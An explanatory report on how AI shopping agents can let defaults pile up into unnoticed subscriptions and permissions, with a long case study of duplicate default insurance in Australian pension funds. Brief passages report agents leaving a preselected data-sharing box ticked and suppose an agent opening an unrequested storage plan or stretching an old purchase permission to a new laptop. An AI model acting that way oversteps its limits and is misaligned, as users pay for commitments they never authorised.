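# Defaults set by AI agents acting for users and the risk of silent accumulation

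## What a default is, and how commitments build up unnoticed

A default is the outcome a person gets if they do nothing. When someone buys a printer online and ignores the delivery options, they get the delivery method the shop has chosen. Nearly every purchase or contract has more settings than a buyer will read, so defaults determine much of what people own and pay for. Most research on defaults concerns cases where a company, employer or government sets them for a human.

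An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as buying or signing up, towards a goal a user gave it. The UK competition authority's paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a possible move from using tools to delegating outcomes. A user who delegates an outcome leaves most of the details for the agent to decide. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

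A couple tells an agent to buy a printer and get it working. The shop also sells an ink subscription at $8 a month. Enrolment is opt-out if the shop signs up every buyer who does not refuse, and opt-in if buyers have to ask for the subscription. The shop could also require a yes or no answer before payment, which is an active choice and has no default. Preselection means the box for the ink is already ticked when the page opens.

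Once it starts, the ink subscription is a commitment, which is a payment, contract or permission that continues until someone ends it. A storage plan for the couple's scans and a standing permission for the agent to reorder paper would also be commitments. Silent accumulation is the growth in a person's commitments that results when starting one takes no decision but ending one does.

### Why defaults stick

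Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. People also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. And the default becomes the reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss even to someone who never asked for it.

In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points on yes-or-no choices. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets and not significant in ten, and in the other two the default lowered uptake. Sampling chance accounted for only 2% of the variation between results. Defaults had a larger effect on consumer decisions, the kind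 shopping agents handle, than on other decisions.

Two trained raters also scored each study for how strongly its design drew on each of the three reasons. Studies that drew more on implied recommendation or reference point tended to find larger effects. The same was not true of effort, but Jachimowicz and colleagues caution against concluding much from this, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Real institutions do vary this. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

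Researchers disagree about how far to trust averages of this kind. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a broader collection of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is laid out. For the group that includes defaults, their correction for unpublished results cut the average from 0.58 to 0.12, and they called the evidence undecided. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a researcher's blog analysis, replies that the corrected models still imply a wide range of true effects, some of them large, which a mean near zero hides. For defaults alone, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives a higher estimate of 0.58 from 14 observations, though with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults often influence people's choices a good deal, but nobody can infer the size of the effect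 in a particular checkout from the average.

One large experiment resembles the couple's situation. In the UK government's *The prevalence and potential harm of defaults in online shopping* (2024), 5,889 people shopped on a mock retail site that offered shipping options and protection plans. Preselecting the more expensive option made people 60% to 70% more likely to take it. Making an option only look preselected had no significant effect.

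An agent probably strengthens all three reasons. Cancelling the ink subscription takes effort, and the couple would first have to find out about it. A choice made by their own assistant looks more like advice than a box already ticked by a shop does, and defaults work better when people trust whoever set them. By the time the couple look, the printer is running and the subscription is already the status quo.

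### How an agent sets a default

The simplest route is for the agent to accept what a seller ticked in advance. The couple's agent reaches the checkout, finds the ink subscription preselected and pays, which turns the shop's default into a commitment. The UK study found 412 defaults in 558 shopping journeys, across 49% of the sites and apps sampled. The Ohio Attorney General's *Consumer Advocate* lists pre-checked boxes among the common causes of accidental enrolment, along with free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. Agents do not reliably undo such settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports two agents that mentioned a ticked data-sharing box in their written reasoning but left it ticked.

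An agent can also fill a gap in the instructions with its own choice. The couple didn't say where scans should go, so the agent opens a cloud storage plan. *Preference Is Not Permission* distinguishes what users like from what they have authorised, and the plan may suit the couple's tastes perfectly but still exceed what they authorised. Whether an agent should buy without asking also depends on factors such as how easily the user can reverse the purchase and how the price compares with what they normally pay. But asking every time hands the work back to the user.

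An agent can also apply an old permission to a new case. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) sorts delegation into levels, from an agent that prepares a basket and waits for approval to one that makes a chain of purchases across several services. It places renewing a subscription within a spending cap near the bottom, as low-risk automation. But each renewal relies on a decision that gets older every year. Suppose the couple once allowed the agent to renew their antivirus software for up to $10 a month. When they get a new laptop, the agent buys a second licence under the same permission. The price is within the cap, but nobody has considered whether the laptop needs the software.

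Programmers already give coding agents standing authority of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users of the company's coding agent had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Some users write rules that let the agent run any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. People grant these permissions to get through one task, but the permissions stay in force afterward.

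### Why the user notices less

A person who clicks through a checkout can see the ticked box on the screen, while a person who delegates sees a plan, perhaps a stream of actions, and then a result. Tang and colleagues had 22 people complete half of a set of shopping and social media tasks alone and watch an agent do the other half. Each website contained one manipulative design. Participants said they had noticed nothing in 59% of cases when they worked alone and in 66% when they supervised. When supervising, they focused on the agent's path, and some never looked at the products it skipped.

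The same people nevertheless avoided harmful preselected settings in 80% of cases when supervising an agent, compared with 33% when acting alone. This was partly because they tended to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected. The agent, OpenAI's Operator, also paused at the preselected setting to ask for confirmation, and participants nearly always examined such requests. Supervision can therefore help when the user is watching and the agent asks for confirmation. However, the groups were small, and participants were watching recorded videos in a session set aside for the purpose.

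*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, reports that users often turned their attention elsewhere while the agent worked. Some had decided that the stakes were too low to justify checking, while others did not realise at the time that they had stopped checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8% of survey respondents paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, and one interviewee described becoming less attentive as permission requests became familiar.

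Adding more permission requests may therefore do little. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of its coding agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This gap does not prove carelessness, since single requests may be harmless more often than whole plans. But we would also expect such a gap if people approved small things, such as an $8 subscription, out of habit.

### The accumulation model

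A simple model shows how these small events add up over time. Let e be the number of commitments a household enters each year, and let h be the yearly rate at which it ends each one it holds. Let S(t) be the number it holds after t years, starting from none.

Over a year the household adds e commitments and drops about h times its stock. The stock therefore changes at the rate e − hS. At first S is small, almost nothing leaves, and the stock grows by nearly e a year. As it grows, more commitments come up for ending, and growth slows. It stops when exits match entries, that is when hS = e, or S = e/h. The full path between those points is

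S(t) = (e/h)(1 − exp(−ht)).

As an invented example, suppose the couple's agent enters six commitments a year (e = 6) and h = 0.25, so a commitment lasts four years on average. The couple would hold about 13 commitments after three years and eventually 24, which at $8 a month each would cost $2,304 a year. For comparison, in *Subscription fatigue is real. Control should be, too*, an article for Mastercard, Fowler puts the American average at more than eight subscriptions and about $118 a month. The couple would pass that monthly sum during their fourth year.

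Changing the two rates gives the following stocks:

| Entries a year (e) | Ending rate (h) | After 1 year | After 3 years | In the end | Final yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 24 | $2,304 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 10.6 | 25.3 | 48 | $4,608 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 12 | $1,152 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 24 | $2,304 |

Doubling h halves the final stock, and doubling e doubles it. An agent can change both rates. It raises e whenever it makes signing up take less effort than thinking about it. It raises h if it looks for things to cancel. The competition authority's illustrative household agent buys and switches services, but it also raises h by flagging unused subscriptions and carrying out approved cancellations. An agent that doubled both rates would still leave the couple with 24 commitments, but they would reach that number sooner.

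The timing helps to explain why nobody notices. In the first year, the careless household holds 5.3 commitments and the one that cancels twice as readily holds 4.7, a difference too small to see on a bank statement. The gap reaches 12 only after many years. If h falls to zero because no one ever reviews anything, the stock grows by e every year and never levels off.

The model is crude because it assumes that a forgotten commitment is as likely to end as a new one. Forgotten commitments probably last longer, in which case the true stock would grow larger than e/h. The model also counts wanted and unwanted commitments alike.

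### Duplicates, drift and harmless accumulation

Unwanted commitments arise in two ways, which need different checks. One is duplication, where a new commitment adds little or nothing to one the person already has. If the couple's phone contract includes cloud storage, the agent's storage plan was a duplicate from its first day. People can also create duplicates without an agent. OpenAI's *How do I avoid being charged twice if I subscribe to ChatGPT* tells customers who subscribed through Apple or Google to cancel there before they start a subscription on the website. Australian pension funds created duplicates nationwide by attaching insurance to each new account a worker opened. A check at sign-up can catch a duplicate if whoever is buying can see what the person already has.

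Drift is a widening gap between the commitments a person holds and those they would choose now. The ink subscription may have been a good buy while a child was printing homework and a poor one after the child left home. A check at the time of purchase would not have caught this problem, because it did not exist yet.

A small extension of the model shows roughly how far drift can go. Suppose that useful commitments become useless at a yearly rate m, and that the couple cancel commitments at a yearly rate h, whether or not they are useful. In the long run, the useless share of the stock is m/(m + h). If m and h are both 0.25, half of the 24 commitments are useless. Those 12 cost $1,152 a year, although all of them were sensible when they began. People do cancel useless commitments sooner when they notice them, so half is on the high side for an attentive household. It may be about right for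 a household that relies on an agent to notice them but hasn't told it to look.

A growing stock of commitments can also be harmless. If the couple would choose all 24 again today, the $2,304 pays for things they want, and the agent has saved them the trouble of arranging them. Many defaults are also benign at the start. In the UK shopping study, 64% of defaults pointed buyers towards options that were cheaper or about the same price. Commitments that lapse when unused do little damage even if everyone forgets them. Standing permissions are harder to judge by cost, since an old permission to spend money or read files does no harm until the agent uses it for something the couple never had in mind.

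## Duplicate insurance in Australian pension accounts

Under Australia's superannuation system, employers must pay part of each worker's wages, 9.5% in 2018, into a pension fund. Workers may choose the fund, but about two-thirds of people who start a job don't, according to *Superannuation* (2018), an inquiry report by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body. When a worker makes no choice, the employer pays into a default fund, which opens an account in the worker's name.

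The account usually came with insurance. From 2013 the law required default products to include cover for death and for total and permanent disability unless the member opted out. About a third of funds added income protection, which replaces part of a person's wages during illness or injury. Funds deducted the premiums from the pension balance, so members never had to make a payment. About 12 million people held insurance this way, and about 80% of the policies had started automatically.

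### How one career produced several policies

Suppose someone starts work in a supermarket at 19, moves to a warehouse at 22 and joins a building firm at 26. The supermarket's default fund opens an account for them and insures them. The warehouse uses a different fund, which opens another account with its own insurance, and the building firm's fund does the same. The two older accounts stay open, and premiums keep coming out of them for as long as they hold money. At 26, the worker is paying for three sets of insurance without having chosen any of them.

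This happened because defaults were, in the Productivity Commission's words, "anchored to the job or the employer, not the member". Each employer picked a fund for its staff without having to check whether a new employee already had a suitable account. The arrangement dated from 1992, when compulsory superannuation grew out of the workplace relations system and funds had close links to employers and unions. It would have caused little trouble for people who stayed with one fund for life, but by 2018, 43% of workers who changed jobs also changed industry.

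People could end up in a new account without deciding to join it, but leaving one required a decision. A government website let people find and merge their accounts, yet between 2014 and 2016 users merged only about 21% of the accounts they found. In terms of the accumulation model, each change of job could add a commitment while the ending rate stayed low. The share of people with several accounts rose fastest between the ages of 18 and 25 and peaked at nearly half among people in their early to mid-forties, although some of them kept a second account on purpose. By the time of the inquiry, the average number of accounts per member had already fallen 39% from its 2009 peak, partly because funds had begun to identify members by their tax numbers.

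Few members examined their insurance. In a Productivity Commission survey of members, 24% did not know whether they had any, and 78% had never changed their default cover. The most common reasons members gave for not opting out were that they lacked the knowledge to decide (35%) or assumed the cover was appropriate (35%). Only 10% mentioned difficulty. This suggests that many people took the default as a recommendation. Opting out may still have been difficult, since most of the members who hadn't opted out had never tried, and nearly half of those who did try did not find it easy.

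### Ten million unintended accounts

Official records showed how many accounts existed but not how many of them people wanted. The Productivity Commission therefore ran five surveys of its own. Two were of members (2,294 and 2,348 respondents), two were of funds (114 and 137 responses), and one was of fund chief executives.

The Productivity Commission estimated the number of unintended duplicate accounts by subtracting the number of members from the number of accounts, then multiplying the difference by 77%, the share that its survey of members indicated was unintended. The result was about 10 million accounts, or 35% of all those held by funds. At a typical fixed fee of A$69 a year, the duplicates cost their owners A$690 million annually. With about 55% of accounts insured, at an average premium of A$340, insurance on the duplicates cost another A$1.9 billion a year. In 2017, about 17%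 of members had insurance in two or more accounts.

Both totals probably overstate what members as a group could have saved. Dormant accounts cost little to run, so their fees help to pay for the active ones. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that servicing an inactive account costs $30 a year, which implies a saving of about $300 million rather than $690 million. A second life insurance policy can also pay out alongside the first, so some of the $1.9 billion in premiums will have returned to families as claims. But these members had never asked for double cover, and the cost fell hardest on the young and the low-paid.

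### What duplicates cost at retirement

The Productivity Commission also modelled whole careers. Its standard worker starts at 21 on $50,000 a year, retires at 67 and earns 5% a year on savings, after inflation and tax but before fees. With one account throughout, this worker retires with $833,000. A second account held for the whole career reduces that to $782,000, a loss of $51,000 or about 6%. If the worker holds the second account only from age 22 to 41, the loss is still $29,000, because the money lost would have kept growing until retirement.

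Such losses are called balance erosion, a term that covers retirement savings lost to fees or insurance premiums and the returns that money would have earned. In separate models, the Productivity Commission estimated erosion from insurance alone by comparing workers with cover to the same workers without it.

| Modelled worker | Starting pay | Average yearly premium | Loss at retirement | Share of balance |
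|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker, death and disability cover | $50,000 | $282 | $35,000 | 4.0% |
| Same, with a second insured account from 22 to 41 | $50,000 | $409 | $55,000 | 6.4% |
| Low-paid worker, death and disability cover | $36,000 | $282 | $35,000 | 5.6% |
| Low-paid manual worker, income protection added | $36,000 | $771 | $85,000 | 13.6% |
| Same, with duplicate policies and years out of work | $36,000 | $995 | $125,000 | 28.2% |

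Duplicates explain only part of the larger losses. For the office worker, a second insured account adds $20,000 to the loss. The manual worker loses $85,000 without a duplicate, because of income protection and the higher premiums that insurers charge for manual jobs. The $125,000 case, which the Productivity Commission calls extreme, adds duplicate policies and a long period out of work, when premiums continue but contributions stop.

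The models omit the benefits of the insurance, both successful claims and the reassurance of having cover. They also measure savings rather than retirement income. Australia's state pension pays more to people with smaller balances, so taxpayers bear part of the loss.

A simpler calculation shows how a small premium grows into sums of this size. Suppose a worker pays $340 at the end of every year from age 21 to 67 for a policy that duplicates another. That makes 46 payments. Suppose also that the money would otherwise have earned 3.5% a year after inflation, fees and tax, roughly what the Productivity Commission found that many funds had delivered over the 21 years to 2017. A payment made k years before retirement would have grown to 340 × 1.035^k. Adding up all 46 payments gives

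340 × (1.035^46 − 1) / 0.035 ≈ $37,600.

Of the roughly $37,500 lost from the final balance, $15,640 is premiums and about $22,000 is growth that the worker never receives. Early premiums account for most of the loss. The $7,820 paid in the first 23 years lowers the final balance by about $25,800, while the same amount paid in the last 23 years lowers it by about $11,700. Young workers were also acquiring new accounts fastest.

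The example assumes a level premium, but real premiums tend to rise with age and then fall as funds reduce cover for older members, so $340 a year puts too much of the cost in the early years. The example also gives the cover no value and ignores account fees. Including the $69 fee brings the loss to about $45,200. Also raising the return to 4%, close to what the modelled worker earns after fees, brings it to about $51,900. The Productivity Commission reached nearly the same figure, $51,000, with premiums that varied by age.

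### Policies that could not pay out

A "zombie" policy is one that a person pays for but cannot claim on. Income protection insurance was the main source of these policies, according to the Productivity Commission. Insurers limit the total a person can receive from all their income protection policies to a share of previous earnings. For example, a worker on $60,000 might have two policies that each promise 75% of salary, when the limit is also 75%. If the worker falls ill, one policy pays $45,000 a year and the other pays nothing, although the worker has paid for both. Someone who has already stopped working may be unable to claim on either, because there is no income to replace.

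Disability cover could also lose much of its value when a person left work. Members with jobs generally had to show they could no longer do that job, or in some policies any job. Those who had been out of work for a period such as 6 or 12 months might instead have to show they could not manage tasks such as bathing, eating and dressing. They typically paid the same premium for this narrower cover. A royal commission on financial misconduct heard about members of one fund, REST, who became totally disabled but could not claim because they had left work and their balances were below a minimum. REST had kept deducting premiums from their accounts.

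Nobody knows how many zombie policies there were. TAL, an insurer, told the inquiry that very few claims failed because of duplicate income protection, and the Productivity Commission accepted that such duplicates were probably a small share of the total. However, refused claims are a poor guide to the number of zombie policies, because most people who pay for one never become ill enough to find out that it is useless, and others have forgotten they have it.

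### The case for insuring people by default

Insurance is usually cheaper when a whole workforce gets it automatically. An insurer that sells policies one at a time has to pay commissions and check each applicant's health. It also attracts people who expect to claim, which raises prices and drives healthier customers away. Opt-out enrolment avoids much of this because healthy people stay in the pool by default. The Productivity Commission found that group policies paid out about 75% to 80% of premiums as claims, compared with 40% to 60% for individual policies. Inertia helped keep the cover cheap, but it also helped create the duplicates, and the price was low partly because some people were paying for policies they could not use.

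The default also covered people who would not have applied or whom an insurer might have rejected. MS Australia, which represents people with multiple sclerosis, told the inquiry that automatic acceptance mattered greatly to people whose illness might cut short their working lives. *Insurance in superannuation* (2018), a report by the country's financial regulator, ASIC, notes that pension funds held 70% of all life insurance policies in Australia. Each year the funds paid about 46,000 death benefits and 17,000 disability benefits.

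It is less clear how much members valued the cover. When the Productivity Commission asked members to trade off features of a pension product, most would pay more for features such as a phone app than for insurance. But the roughly 30% with low financial literacy valued insurance fairly highly, perhaps because they had little savings. The Commission concluded that default cover was good value for many people and poor value for others, such as young workers without dependants. It did not consider whether insurance should become opt-in for everyone, because that was outside the inquiry's remit.

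None of these arguments justifies duplicate cover. The low price of group cover is a good reason to give a worker one policy, but not three.

### The industry's voluntary code

Industry bodies responded to public criticism by publishing a code of practice in December 2017. Funds that adopted it would limit premiums to 1% of their members' estimated average salary, or publish their reasons for charging more. They would stop income protection 13 months after a member's last contribution, but would stop death and disability cover at that point only if the account held less than $6,000. A member who could not claim because another policy had already paid could get back up to six years of premiums.

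The Productivity Commission called the code a step in the right direction but concluded that it "falls well short" of best practice. An earlier draft would have bound the funds that signed it, but the final version let them depart from its rules if they explained why. ASIC also found "significant weaknesses", including in how the industry would monitor and enforce the code.

The rule on dormant accounts was also too narrow to remove many duplicates. A forgotten account with $20,000 in it would lose its income protection but keep paying for death and disability cover until the balance fell below $6,000. The rule excluded members who had ever adjusted their automatic cover, even if they had since forgotten about it. The Productivity Commission wanted the industry to make a stronger code enforceable within two years. It also called for legislation on inactive accounts and young members, and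 for a default account that would follow workers between jobs. Those two proposals shaped the reforms of 2019 to 2021.

### Why no single fund could see the harm

The code's premium limit applied to each fund separately. A worker with accounts in three funds could pay each one close to 1% of an average salary, and all three funds would comply. Each fund's records would show an insured member paying an acceptable premium, so only someone who could see all three accounts would notice that the worker was paying for the same insurance three times.

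A fund knew when a member's contributions stopped, but not why. The member might have found a new job with new insurance, or might be on parental leave and still relying on the old policy. About 18% of members with several accounts told the Productivity Commission that they kept them for insurance reasons. Cancelling the wrong policy could leave a family without cover. Funds could search for a member's other accounts through a tax office service if the member agreed, but some didn't use it because it cost money to set up. Funds also collected fees on the accounts they left alone, and the inquiry found some funds seemingly reluctant to act when their interests conflicted with those of members.

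Even a fund that held the records needed to find duplicate accounts might not merge them. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v AustralianSuper Pty Ltd* (2025), the country's largest fund admitted that it had failed to merge duplicate accounts belonging to 90,788 of its members. A 2010 government review had explained that when a worker took several jobs in one industry, each employer might enrol them in the same fund again, perhaps under a different address. From July 2013 the law required every fund to search its own records for duplicates at least once a year and to merge them when that was in the member's interest. The law did not require funds to look for accounts held elsewhere.

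AustralianSuper went almost nine years without the procedure the law required. Its members lost about $69 million, or roughly $760 each, in extra fees, premiums and missed returns. The fund repaid them, and the court imposed a $27 million penalty. In her judgment, quoted in ASIC (2025), Justice Hespe blamed poor systems, too few staff and a lack of senior oversight. She said some internal correspondence suggested that people at the fund had lost sight of members' interests and were "seeking to hold on to as many accounts as possible".

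## Australia's reversal of the insurance default, and who lost cover

The pension industry's voluntary code took effect in July 2018, but the Australian government had already announced it would legislate. In *Treasury Laws Amendment (Putting Members' Interests First) Bill 2019*, a briefing for members of parliament, Ayoub quotes Kelly O'Dwyer, the minister responsible: "I gave them a chance to fix it and they didn't." In 2019, parliament passed two laws that switched insurance from opt-out to opt-in for millions of accounts and ordered the tax office to merge small, forgotten ones. A third law, in 2021, made a worker's account follow them from job to job.

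### Three limits on automatic insurance

Since July 2019, funds have had to cancel insurance on any account that goes 16 months without a contribution, unless the member asks to keep it. This stops premiums on accounts that people leave behind when they change jobs. For the worker with insured accounts from a supermarket, a warehouse and a building firm, only the building firm's fund would still be charging for insurance 16 months after the warehouse's last contribution.

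The other two limits began in 2020, when insurance became opt-in for new members under 25 and for accounts that had never reached $6,000. Many young workers have no dependants, and premiums take a large share of a small balance. Under these rules, the supermarket's fund would not have insured the worker at 19 unless the worker had asked. Once a member is 25 or older and has $6,000 in the account, insurance is opt-out again.

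Both limits were in the first bill until the Greens persuaded the Senate to remove them, arguing that they would harm young people in manual jobs. The government put them into a separate bill two days after the first one passed. Cbus, a fund for building workers, warned that the limits would affect about 200,000 of its members. It expected about a third of those who lost cover to be unable to get it back because of their health or other risks. AustralianSuper had already made insurance opt-in for under-25s, but it wanted to keep the default for active accounts below $6,000.

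The government eventually allowed an exception for dangerous jobs, and nestegg reports that the minister gave police officers, truck drivers, farmers and concreters as examples. Each fund decides whether to use the exception. Only a few have used it, according to ASFA's *Insurance provided through superannuation* (2026), a paper from the pension funds' main industry body.

The Productivity Commission supported opt-in insurance for under-25s. It was less firm about the $6,000 limit, and thought the case for it was stronger while people could still end up with several default accounts.

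The limits can also conflict. IOOF, a financial services company, gave parliament the example of a member over 25 who joins a fund with $5,000 and whose employer soon stops contributing. After 13 months, investment growth takes the balance to $6,000, so the fund has to insure the member. Two months later, the fund has to warn the member that their insurance is about to end because the account is inactive.

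### How the tax office finds and merges accounts

The first law also dealt with existing duplicate accounts. If an account holds less than $6,000 and has received nothing for 16 months, the fund generally has to send the money to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO). The ATO then looks for an active account belonging to the same person. If the combined balance would be at least $6,000, the ATO must merge the two accounts within 28 days of establishing that it can. Otherwise it holds the money for the owner.

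The ATO can do this because funds report their members' accounts to it, so it can see accounts across funds, which no single fund could. Members can see the same information. In *Trend towards single accounts* (2026), the ATO tells people to log in through myGov, the government's online portal, to find forgotten accounts and move the money into their main one. It also advises them to check before moving money whether they would lose valuable insurance.

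A list of accounts does not show which ones a person has good reason to keep, so the law relies on signs that the owner is paying attention. A fund does not have to hand over a small account if, for example, the owner has changed its investments or insurance, named a beneficiary, or told the ATO that the account is not inactive.

### Making the account follow the worker

Merging accounts does not stop employers from opening new ones. The 2021 law addressed this with a rule called stapling, which began on 1 November that year. An employer still asks each new employee to choose a fund. If the employee doesn't choose, the employer must ask the ATO whether the employee already has a fund and, if so, pay into it. The employer can open a new default account only if the ATO finds no existing fund. If this rule had applied throughout the worker's career, the warehouse and the building firm would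 both have paid into the supermarket's fund.

Before answering an employer's request, the ATO checks that the employer employs the person, to prevent fraud. In 2024–25 it received 61,000 requests without an established employment relationship, which it puts at 19% of the total. That implies about 320,000 requests in total, a small number given that about 12 million people receive employer contributions. But employers do not need to make a request when a new employee chooses a fund.

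A stapled account can also be unsuitable for the worker. A fund designed for shop workers might have excluded or restricted disability cover for someone who moved into construction. Most funds removed such exclusions after an industry standard banned them from default cover for claims arising on or after 10 December 2022, according to Actuaries Digital's *Your Future Your Super (YFYS)* (2024). Workers can also remain tied to a fund with poor returns, a concern raised in the Australian Treasury's *Your Future, Your Super Review* (2023).

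The same review heard that some employers avoided stapling by encouraging new staff to make an active choice of fund. Some software employers use to sign up staff also advertised funds. An employee who picked an advertised fund would get a new account while the old one stayed open. Asking people to choose therefore does not prevent duplicate accounts unless they can see the accounts they already have.

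Parliament has since changed the law so that employers can look up an employee's existing fund before offering the choice. From July 2026 it also restricted advertising at this stage. Software companies may promote certain other funds only once they can show employees any account they already have. The government rejected a complete ban, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2026). It estimated that software companies would recover their lost advertising income by charging employers up to $234 million more.

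### What cleared old duplicates and what prevented new ones

Most of the visible improvement came before stapling. The number of accounts held by funds fell from 27.4 million in June 2019 to 24.8 million in June 2020. ASFA's *An Update on Superannuation Account Balances* (2026) attributes the drop to the transfer of small inactive accounts to the ATO and to the closure of funds that held such accounts. The share of people with four or more accounts fell from 4% in 2019 to 1%. But the ATO still holds some of the transferred money, so the drop overstates how many accounts merged.

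The evidence for stapling is weaker. The ATO credits it with helping to raise the share of people with a single account from 76% in 2022 to 79% in 2025, but transfers of inactive accounts continued during those years, and there was no comparison group. ASFA calls stapling's effect on total account numbers "less discernible", and Actuaries Digital judged that stapling was falling short of expectations because of how employers sign up new staff.

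In the accumulation model, transfers raise the rate at which commitments end, and stapling lowers the rate at which people enter them. Transfers reduce the total immediately, but the effect of stapling is harder to measure because it consists of accounts that nobody opened. ASFA reports that the total has stayed fairly steady since stapling began, even though the workforce has grown, which suggests that stapling has had some effect.

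By June 2026, almost 15 million people, or 79% of account holders, had one account, the same percentage as a year earlier. About 4 million had more than one. Among people aged 41 to 45, between 21% and 23% had more than one, whereas the Productivity Commission had found that the share peaked at nearly half around that age.

Many of the remaining second accounts are deliberate. Someone with a health condition may keep an old account because no new insurer would offer the same cover. ASFA counts about 725,000 accounts that people use only to pay for insurance. ASFA also estimates that about 2 million unwanted duplicates remain, compared with the Productivity Commission's estimate of 10 million in 2018. The two estimates use different methods, but the fall is too large to be due to method alone.

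### How coverage and premiums changed

Far fewer people now have insurance through their pension fund, and those who do pay more for it. The table combines ASFA's figures with 2018 payout ratios from *Life Insurance Claims and Disputes Statistics* (2019), published by APRA, the regulator of insurers and pension funds.

| | Death, 2018 | Death, 2025 | Disability, 2018 | Disability, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
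| Lives insured | 13.4 million | 9.3 million | 12.2 million | 8.2 million |
| Average yearly premium | $188 | $240 | $184 | $305 |
| Average amount insured | $198,600 | $228,000 | $171,450 | $190,000 |
| Premium per $1,000 of cover | $0.95 | $1.05 | $1.07 | $1.61 |
| Claims paid as a share of premiums | 81% | 78% | 73% | 105% |

Premiums rose partly because policies became larger. For each $1,000 of cover, the price of death insurance rose by 11% and the price of disability insurance by 50%. Before the reforms, the Australian Government Actuary had predicted that premiums for members over 25 would rise by 7% to 10% as other people left the pool. The increase for death cover was close to that, but the increase for disability cover was much larger, which ASFA links to a surge in claims, particularly for mental illness. By 2025 insurers were paying out more in disability claims than they received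 in premiums. The averages would also have risen somewhat even if nobody's price had changed, because they no longer included the younger members who had lost cover, and younger members usually pay less.

The fall in lives insured also doesn't measure how many people lost all their insurance. APRA defines a life insured as a person covered under a policy. Its *Financial Sector (Collection of Data) (reporting standard) determination No. 42 of 2018* (2018) requires each insurer to count the people it covers, so someone insured through two funds with different insurers can appear twice. Many members held duplicate policies before the reforms, so the end of those policies probably explains a good part of the fall.

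The number has been stable since. Insurance Business' *APRA and ASIC map 2025 life claims and disputes* reports 9.24 million lives with death cover in December 2025.

### Testing ASFA's estimate of missed benefits

ASFA wants the government to restore much of the old default. It estimates that the 2019 laws cost families about $670 million a year in death benefits, from about 5,000 deaths. It also estimates that about 11,000 people a year miss out on $1.5 billion in disability benefits.

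The first estimate comes from a fall in death claims, from 15,367 in the year to June 2018 to 10,178 in the year to June 2023. Claims had recovered to 12,106 by 2025, which narrows the gap from about 5,200 to about 3,300. At ASFA's average of roughly $133,000 per claim, the missed benefits would be about $430 million. That may be too low, because the workforce grew after 2018 and claims would probably have grown with it. But a missing claim does not always mean that someone died uninsured, because a person with two policies in 2018 would have produced two claims. If the reforms ended one policy, the family still received a payment from the other.

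Disability claims rose over the same period, from 15,969 to 21,282 in 2025, so ASFA could not use the same method. It assumed instead that people who lost cover would have claimed as often as those who kept it. Applying the 2025 claim rate, based on 8.2 million insured lives, to the 4 million lives that dropped out gives about 10,200 claims, close to ASFA's 11,000.

This assumption is questionable. Some accounts were inactive because their owners had stopped working, and many policies applied a stricter test to people without jobs. Insurers rejected three in five claims under that test, according to *Trustees should harness their data to improve the insurance they provide* (Eccleston, 2021). But some young workers face unusually high risks. Mine Super, a fund for miners, told parliament that its younger members claimed more often than those in other industries.

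ASFA acknowledges that people without insurance no longer pay premiums, but it does not calculate what they save. Between 2018 and 2025, lives insured fell by 4.10 million for death and 3.96 million for disability. At 2018 average premiums, the yearly saving is

4.10 million × $188 + 3.96 million × $184 ≈ $1.5 billion.

At 2025 average premiums, it is

4.10 million × $240 + 3.96 million × $305 ≈ $2.2 billion.

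ASFA's estimate of missed benefits also comes to about $2.2 billion. Members as a group therefore lost about $0.7 billion a year at the old prices and roughly broke even at the new ones. The new prices fit the disability estimate better, since recent claims are part of the reason those premiums rose.

Multiplying the saved premiums by the share that insurers normally pay out gives another estimate of the missed benefits, which is slightly more favourable to the reforms.

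| Premiums and payout ratios used | Premiums saved | Benefits missed | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.50 billion | $1.16 billion | $0.34 billion |
| 2025 | $2.19 billion | $2.03 billion | $0.16 billion |

All these calculations treat the people who lost cover as average customers, but many were young, and young people usually pay lower premiums and are less likely to die. Both sides of the comparison are therefore probably too high, though not necessarily by the same proportion. The Productivity Commission expected premiums to rise for the remaining members largely because other people had been subsidising them. If that is right, the people who lost cover had been paying more than their risk justified, and the reforms saved them more than the table shows.

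Even if the totals balance, the gains and losses fall on different people. At 2025 prices, someone who lost both kinds of cover saves $545 a year, while a family that would have claimed after a death loses about $133,000. A parent with a mortgage might willingly pay $545 to avoid that risk, but a student with no dependants might not. ASFA's argument is stronger for people like the parent, whose inactive account may have held their only policy.

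### Losing insurance without noticing

Under the new default, people can lose insurance they are counting on, whereas the old default charged them for insurance they had forgotten. Funds must write to members several times before cancelling cover on an inactive account, but ASFA points out that funds often lack a current address and that many people do not read the letters. A family may discover the cancellation only when it tries to claim. If the fund followed the rules, a complaint is unlikely to help, because the financial complaints authority cannot order a fund to break the law. In Libatique's *Thousands die uninsured as super settings cut default cover*, ASFA's policy chief, James Koval, called the mechanism "too blunt".

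ASFA represents the funds that provide the insurance, so it has an interest in the outcome. It cites a survey it commissioned, in which 76% of people said yes when asked whether knowing they had cover through their pension gave them confidence about their financial future, but the question did not mention the price.

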